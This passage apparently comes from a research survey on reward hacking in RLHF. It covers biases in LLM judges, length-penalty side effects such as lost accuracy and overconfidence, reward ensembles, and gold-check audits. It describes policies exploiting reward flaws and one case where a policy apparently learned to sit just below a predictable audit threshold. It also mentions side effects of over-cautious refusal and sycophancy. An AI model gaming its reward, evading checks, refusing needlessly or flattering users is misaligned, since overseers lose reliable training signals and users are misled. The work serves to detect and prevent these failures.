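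A stronger judge helped more, but not consistently. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 61.7 percent, but no upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next produced a statistically reliable gain on any of the three datasets of paired answers. The newest MiniMax model tested still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

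Some biases are common to many judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of answers' verbosity correlated at 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently distinguish long answers from wordy ones more than the judges do. A reward that penalized verbosity as rated by these judges would largely penalize length, including useful detail. Averaging more such judges would not change that.

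### Reactions to wording, order and nothing at all

A light sensor produces a small "dark current" even in complete darkness. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, use the term for a judge's tendency to prefer one of two answers that are both empty or exactly the same. Their proposed datasheet for judges reports this along with three other properties:

- how often the judge prefers one of two answers that meet the same requirements in different words
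- how reliably it picks the better answer when one meets all of the other's requirements and at least one more
- how readily it declares a tie

Showing each pair in both orders separates two reasons for a false preference. A judge that picks the same answer both times is responding to its wording, and one that picks the same slot both times is responding to position. A judge may also choose in one order and declare a tie in the other, so that only half of its verdicts are false preferences:

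false preference rate = stable + positional + one-sided / 2

Suppose a judge compares 60 pairs of equally good answers and has a stable preference in 12, a positional one in 18 and a one-sided one in 6. Counting one-sided preferences as half, the rate is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.55. The stable preferences are the most dangerous in a reward because a policy can learn the preferred wording. It can't choose which slot its answer appears in, and showing both orders cancels much of the position bias.

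Three judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters had different biases. Llama-3.1-8B often preferred one of two identical or empty answers, and its preferences between equally good answers were inconsistent when their order changed. Qwen2.5-14B passed the test with identical and empty answers, but wording and position affected its other choices. Both effects were rare in Qwen2.5-32B.

Telling a judge to declare more ties removes false preferences but also some correct ones. On 204 comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-32B made 168 correct choices and 35 wrong ones. When told to choose only if the difference was material, it made 120 correct choices and 16 wrong ones, and its ties rose from 1 to 67. It showed no preference between identical answers under either instruction, so testing it on identical answers could not have revealed the loss of correct choices.

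A judge can also do well on average but poorly in one area. In a larger test of 485 tasks, a Qwen3.5 judge agreed with the benchmark in 86 percent of comparisons overall but only 59 percent of those about following precise instructions. With the stricter instruction, agreement on these comparisons fell to 38 percent, counting ties as failures.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's scores decide which answer to keep. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

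The first number is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. These differences can't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt, and for the same reason they drop out of the covariance law.

Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by its recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that it delivers.

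If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score recovers none of the possible gain from choosing the best answer instead of a random one, even if it correctly scores the whole group above the answers to a harder prompt. GPT-5 recovered 21 percent of the possible gain. Ties were a major reason it didn't recover more, because it used only about 20 different scores and gave two thirds of the pairs equal scores.

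Other judges varied widely. This table comes from 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. So a developer can make a judge look much better by including easy cases. The problem may be worse when all the answers come from one model, as they do in training. In a pilot of that kind, with just 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2 percent.

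Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent in a test with two candidates. Direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately when another test compared all pairs among four candidates under a cost limit. The reference scores are also proxies, and recovery measures only how much quality the judge gains, not which kind it sacrifices.

### Judge cards and reward models

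The LLJ Cards proposed by Chehbouni and colleagues could put such findings into a standard format. The questions fall under five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Several questions would reveal parts of a failure signature if the answers were specific enough:

| Question on the cards | An answer that would help |
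|---|---|
| What do the criteria miss? | Qualities that training might reduce |
| Did the test set include edge cases or hard cases? | Scores for empty, padded and off-topic answers |
| Has the user tested validity? | Correlations with length, formatting and confidence among answers to one prompt |
| Does the user present non-aggregated results? | Error rates for each task, dimension and checklist line |
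| What could go wrong if others build on the results? | Changes in policies that have already trained on the judge |

The question about non-aggregated results is the most useful of these, because a single average can't show strengths and weaknesses separately. But the cards don't prescribe particular measurements. Someone could answer the validity question with one correlation over all prompts, the figure that made GPT-5 look better at choosing answers than it was.

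The studies in this group all examine prompted judges, and none fits its psychometric model to a trained reward model such as HPS or the Skywork models. At least three established methods would be worth trying on trained reward models.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden causes behind many correlated scores. According to Zhu, Feuer and colleagues have applied it to LLM judges, along with Cronbach's alpha, which is related to KR-20. Factor analysis needs several scores for each answer, but many reward models give only one.

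Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as the answer, the judge and the wording of the instructions. Zhu describes a study that would paraphrase a judge's instructions while keeping the answers and checklist fixed, but has not run it. A reward model usually has no instructions to paraphrase, so a similar study would have to vary something else, such as the training data or the random seed.

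Differential item functioning occurs when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For a reward, the groups could be hedged and direct answers of equal accuracy, similar to Fein and colleagues' matched-pair test. Choi and colleagues suggest that future work use tests for differential item functioning to study whether judges are biased by an answer's position or length, or towards their own outputs.

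A larger gap is that none of these studies trained a policy on the judges it profiled. They measured agreement, consistency or error on fixed outputs, and Landesberg also selected among those outputs. It is therefore unknown whether a judge's profile predicts which qualities training will damage. The closest evidence is still Wen and colleagues' comparison by subject.

A direct test would start with two judges that agree with experts equally often but each have a weakness the other lacks. One might give credit to answers with unsupported facts, and the other to answers with missing steps. Researchers would record the faults they expect from training on each judge, train several copies of one policy on each, and have people check the results for both faults. If the two groups of policies differed no more than repeated runs on the same judge, profiles of the judges' weaknesses would be of little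 use for choosing a reward.

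## Correcting and combining rewards

Developers routinely subtract points for length when a reward favours long answers, and combine rewards that have different weaknesses. Both methods can go wrong because of correlations, which exist among the features of an answer and among the errors of different rewards.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured what else changed when a penalty made a chatbot's answers shorter. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on this reward:

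reward = score from a Skywork reward model − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer gains 2.7 points. The researchers trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. The model also had to state the probability that each of its TriviaQA answers was right.

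| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

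After training with the penalty, the model answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly, stated more confidence in its answers, and became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged from the original model, so the penalty caused the damage. Anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success.

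Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias shifts the optimization onto another. In their explanation, language models often hedge and elaborate when they are uncertain, while reward models tend to score confident wording higher. A length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop the hedges, as in the invented example with three features and two rewards.

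The evidence that the optimization moved to confidence in particular is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to more confident answers. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy too, though they consider refusals an unlikely explanation. The four runs at λ = 8 evidently differed a lot, since the 95 percent interval for their TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52.

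The side effects of a length penalty can vary between setups. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and others in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty, but a different reward model, became over-cautious and refused requests. Sycophancy is another possible side effect. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, the responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. By the covariance law, a length penalty could therefore increase endorsement. However, when the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, the verdict had no reliable relation to the response's length. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the training experiment.

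### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality rose and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
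| Rises | success | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

If TriviaQA accuracy represents true quality and stated confidence is irrelevant to it, the penalty of λ = 8 belongs in the bottom right cell. Under the definition, a change in either direction counts, so a length penalty that improved accuracy and also happened to reduce flattery would be a contaminated success, even though few people would object.

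Overcorrection has two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case weakening it will help. Or it may remove something useful, as when a length penalty discourages necessary detail, in which case no strength will improve on the original reward. Training with several correction strengths can distinguish the two causes.

### Why benchmark scores cannot tell them apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward on an audit distribution, such as a public benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a test, even if the tester knows the true reward of every output. In their proof, they keep the reward, the correction and the audit data fixed and change only the starting policy.

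Suppose true quality is accuracy alone, and a reward gives 1 point per standard deviation for each of three features: length, confidence and accuracy. The correction removes the length term. It looks perfect in the audit data because the three features are unrelated there. Its effect in training depends on how the features are related in the policy's own answers. With normally distributed features and β = 1, removing the length term changes each feature by exactly minus its covariance with length. The table adapts the proof but reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

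| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

Discouraging length favours the better answers from Policy A, which writes more when it knows less, but the worse answers from Policy D, which writes more when it knows more. No score computed from the audit data can distinguish A from D, because the data contain nothing about either. Adding more kinds of question to the benchmark doesn't help if the answers still come from sources other than A and D.

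Ranking accuracy also does not measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β. A correction that changes the spread of scores can therefore change how far the policy moves without changing the reward's ranking accuracy.

The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look alike, but not how often they do. It also depends on the audit outputs coming from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows β can weight each output by e^(reward/β) to estimate what training will do. The covariance forecast is a first-order version of the same calculation. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

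A second theorem shows that we can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true quality and the other irrelevant features on the outputs of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, a gold reward or human ratings must stand in for true quality.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that the policy's outputs improved, but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's outputs, although it is one of the features a length correction seems most likely to affect. Many of these corrections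 may have worked well, but the published evidence can't rule out substitution.

The researchers also retested a correction by Zeyu Huang, Zihan Qiu and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n chooses between, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, the Allen Institute's reward model picked a correct answer from 64 candidates on 67.9 percent of school maths problems, down from 71.5 percent. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues did better, moving the correlation within prompts towards zero in all five reward models. On open-ended prompts, the answers selected after this correction won more often than before for four of the five models, but won only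 46.2 percent of comparisons for the Allen Institute's model.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a reward should:

- optimize a policy against the corrected reward, with best-of-n or a short training run, and report the change in quality
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in that policy's outputs
- report the standard deviation of the reward's scores before and after the correction
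- repeat the test with a second starting policy from a different model family
- try weaker versions of the correction if quality does not improve

These rules are demanding but reasonable, since each covers a way a correction can look successful but fail. A policy that passes could still have exploited a feature that nobody measured, so Lamparth and colleagues say that a clean result means only "no substitution within the measured panel". The same limit applies to corrections that target several features together.

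### When a second reward helps

A developer can also leave each reward as it is and combine several into an ensemble. The simplest rules are to average the scores or to take the lowest. Suppose two rewards score four answers as follows:

| Answer | True quality | Reward A | Reward B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploits a small flaw in A | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
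| Exploits a large flaw in A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Exploits a small flaw in both | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging protects against the small flaw in A but not the large one, while the minimum protects against both. Neither helps against a flaw that A and B share. The minimum can also rank a sound answer too low, because an answer must score well on both rewards. If B wrongly scored the sound answer 3, its minimum would drop to 3, below the minimum scores of the flawed answers that exploit only A.

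Averaging two rewards reduces ordinary random error more than taking their minimum does. If the rewards have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a variance of 1, the error variance is 0.50 for the average and 0.68 for the minimum. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variances are 0.95 and 0.97, so the second reward barely reduces the error under either rule.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for optimization. When the best of K answers wins, its score tends to be too high, because an answer with a lucky error is more likely to win. For normally distributed errors and an average over rewards, this overstatement is on average at most

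√(2 × variance of the averaged error × log K)

plus any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With K = 16, the limit is 2.35 for one reward. A second reward lowers it to 1.67 if the errors are independent but only to 2.30 if they have a correlation of 0.9.

Disagreement between rewards does not reveal the most dangerous errors, which are the ones all the rewards share. Suppose every reward in an ensemble adds one point for polished prose. Their scores are the same as flawless rewards would give if polished answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these two situations, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence. An ensemble can also work well despite a great deal of disagreement, because independent errors cause disagreement but largely cancel in the average.

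The outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer uses one gold reward as the standard, each of its mistakes looks like a mistake shared by all the other rewards. Two gold rewards with unrelated errors would solve this, but such pairs may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reliable standard.

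### From early ensembles to recent tests

Much of the work on ensembles goes back to two studies from 2023. In one, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. They compared the average of the models' scores, the minimum, and a third rule, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.25, scores of 12 and 4 give 8 − 0.25 × 16 = 4, while scores of 9 and 9 give 9. The third rule lowers the score only when the models disagree, so it also fails against errors they share.

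Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members differ in pretraining than when they differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. But policies still exploited the failures that all members shared.

Recent tests had similar results. Afrin and Shihab combined five reward models from three families and used them to choose among 32 answers that a very small language model gave to each maths problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 percent of the 120 test problems.

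| Rule for combining scores | Problems where it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Plain average | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to reduce shared error | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better than the plain average, since a difference of 0.8 points is one problem in 120. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points (interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over every possible single model. The ensemble reduced overstatement much more clearly than it improved the choices. In another test, ensembles of four reward models had about the same error variance as 1.5 independent models.

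An ensemble can also do worse than a single reward. Wang, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the minimum of their Qwen and Llama rewards. Judges from an unrelated model family preferred its answers to the starting policy's in 61.4 percent of comparisons, against 66.6 percent for policies trained on the Qwen reward alone. Its answers also grew to an average of 728 tokens. The two rewards came from different model families but were trained on the same preference data, and perhaps neither penalized long answers. This result comes from only two runs, but it shows that combining rewards from different model families doesn't guarantee better results.

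A different approach limits how far each part of a combined reward can rise. Ted Moskovitz and colleagues, also in 2023, found that increases in each component beyond a certain level coincide with worse outputs, and that this level depends on how the components are correlated. They used these levels as thresholds and adjusted the weights during training to push the policy towards each threshold without giving it an incentive to go further. For example, a threshold on HPS could stop rewarding colour once pictures began to look oversaturated, whereas a fixed weight would keep rewarding more. However, setting the thresholds requires some measure of true quality, and they may need resetting for a new policy.

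*PIRA* (2025) argues that constraining optimization often leaves some of a model's potential unused, and that ensembles give only partial protection. Two newer methods are designed for the worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO by taking the lowest of several implied rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under the worst reward whose correlation with the proxy is at least some assumed value, which is 0.4 in its language-model experiments. Assuming a lower correlation protects against more possible errors but makes the policy more cautious, and there is no way to tell from the proxy's scores which value is right.

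Fixed weights are also risky because a newly added reward can weaken the influence of one that was limiting a flaw, as the GPT-4o case suggests.

### Choosing rewards that fail differently

The best reward to average with another may not be the most accurate one. Suppose reward A has an error variance of 1. Reward B has the same error variance, but its errors correlate at 0.8 with A's. Reward C is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.69, but its errors are independent of A's. Averaging A with B gives an error variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.90, while averaging A with C gives (1 + 1.69) / 4 = 0.67.

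Discriminant evidence can help a developer choose which rewards to combine. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, correlations between two rewards' scores for unrelated qualities suggest a shared bias, so a developer would look for rewards where these correlations are low. Profiles from matched pairs can also guide this choice. GRM and RM-Mistral had nearly opposite weaknesses on RewardHackBench, so combining them would be a good test of whether such weaknesses cancel in training, but nobody seems to have run it.

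The image experiments by Hong and colleagues come closest to such a test. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO still left distorted objects in the images, and ArtifactReward targets these distortions. The table shows how adding it changed the overall WISE score, which weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1.

| Training reward | Without ArtifactReward | With ArtifactReward |
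|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 |
| T2I-R1 (four existing rewards) | 0.392 | 0.404 |

T2I-R1 already combined four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the picture. Adding ArtifactReward, which measures something the other four missed, still improved it. But ArtifactReward was also the most accurate scorer on the diagnostic image pairs, so its accuracy may matter as much as its difference from the others. The gain also depends on the benchmark's weights. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.495 to 0.558 but lowered aesthetics from 0.568 to 0.520, so someone who valued aesthetics more than realism might prefer the original.

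### Gold checks during training

A gold reward is usually too expensive to score every answer in training, but it can score some of them. Wang, Du and colleagues tested how best to use a limited number of such checks, which they call audits. They trained their Qwen policy on the Qwen reward and, with a fixed probability, replaced an answer's proxy score with

gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

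Rent is the gap between proxy and gold score. The tolerance was the level of rent that 90 percent of the starting policy's answers stayed below. F sets the size of the fine.

Suppose an answer has a gold score of 0.2 and its rent exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If the answer is checked, it gets 0.2 − 2.5 = −2.3 with F = 5, and 0.2 − 25 = −24.8 with F = 50. If checks happen 20 percent of the time with F = 5 and 2 percent of the time with F = 50, the expected fine is 0.5 points in both cases. In the simplest economic models of crime, equal expected fines deter equally.

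| Condition | Answers checked | F | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | none | 0.666 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.708 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Checks without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 |
| Length penalty, no checks | 0% | none | 0.604 |

Frequent checks with small fines led to a higher win rate than rare checks with large fines. Across the three conditions with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the frequency of checks (interval 0.016 to 0.065). One likely reason is that rare, large fines make training erratic. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2 percent of answers checked and −7.5 with 20 percent, so at 2 percent a few fined answers dominated whole updates.

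More frequent checks also bring more gold scores into training, which could help even without fines. Checking 5 percent of answers without fines raised the win rate by 0.014, a third of the gain from the same checks with fines. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that the fines produced most of the gain. That is reasonable at 5 percent, but they had no control without fines at 20 percent. If the benefit of gold scores grew in proportion to the number of checks, it would reach 0.056 at 20 percent, more than the 0.048 gained there with fines.

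Targeted checks examined an answer whenever the Qwen reward scored it much higher than the Llama reward. They produced the highest win rate, but mainly because there were more of them. The threshold selected 5 percent of the starting policy's answers, but the two rewards' scores diverged during training, which raised the share to 8.2 percent. For every thousand checks, random checking raised the win rate by 0.0028 and targeted checking by 0.0026. Random checking also requires a predictable number of checks, and it can catch errors that the two rewards share, which targeted checks would miss.

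A policy may also learn to evade checks that follow a predictable rule. Under targeted checks, 3.7 percent more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1 percent more under random checks. The interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 points, includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

Using gold checks in training complicates later evaluation, because the policy can learn to satisfy the gold reward as well. Rare, severe checks cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but scores from judges in an unrelated model family barely improved. The developer therefore needs another evaluator that was not used in training.

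### Checks before a large run

A developer can look for failures with the tests that take the fewest resources first, starting with those that need no training. The sizes in this table are illustrative, and those for the forecast and best-of-n match the sampling by Wang, Zhang and colleagues and by Wang, Du and colleagues.

| Check | Example of the work involved | What it is best at catching |
|---|---|---|
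| Feature list | a few days of reading and discussion | loopholes visible in the formula, and qualities nobody planned to measure |
| Matched pairs | 20 features with 200 pairs each, or 8,000 scores | sensitivity to irrelevant features and blindness to relevant ones |
| Covariance forecast | 16 answers to each of 200 prompts | the early direction of common features |
| Best-of-n | 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts | uncommon answers with very high scores |
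| Short training runs | 12 runs of 200 steps | behaviours that the policy has to learn, and side effects of corrections |

**The feature list** limits what the later steps can find. It should include the features users complain about, the qualities that matter most, and whatever is likely to accompany a feature the developer plans to penalize. If the developer plans to penalize length, for example, the list should include confidence, caveats and useful detail. The developer should also check how the reward scores an empty answer, a refusal and a clarifying question, which takes almost no effort. Even a long list may miss an unexpected feature like OpenAI's goblins.

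**Matched pairs** test each listed feature separately. If a reward scores each of 200 correct answers above a copy containing a factual error, its failure rate on such pairs is probably below 1.5 percent. A failure on this test should be investigated further. A reward that cannot detect an essential quality should be combined with one that can, even if it does well on other tests.

**The covariance forecast** uses the policy's own answers, so it includes correlations that matched pairs are designed to remove, such as one between length and caveats. It should not be used to choose the best overall correction, because its ranking of edits by rent had reversed by step 200 in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

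**Best-of-n** shows people which answers the reward scores highest. The 16 answers per prompt from the forecast allow a small version without more sampling. Larger samples can include rarer answers, but a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only a 23 percent chance of appearing among 256 answers to a prompt. Best-of-n also cannot show behaviour that the policy would have to learn in training, which may be why it missed the Qwen reward's bias toward formatting.

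**Short training runs** are the most expensive of the five checks and the only one that changes the policy. The 12 runs could compare the original and corrected rewards on two starting policies, with three repeats of each combination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 200-step runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 14 GPU-hours each, so 12 would take about 170 GPU-hours. A larger model would need far more. The developer should measure every feature on the list in the resulting outputs, have people read a sample, and use an evaluator that shares as little as possible with the reward.

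If a check leads the developer to change the reward, they should repeat the matched pairs and every step after them, since the change may have moved the problem to another feature. No published study has tested the whole sequence, so its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. Some failures will start only after the short runs have ended, as with the *ScalePRM* grader that looked sound until step 400. If the developer measures the same features on held-out prompts at each checkpoint of the large run, they may be able to stop the run before it uses most of the compute.
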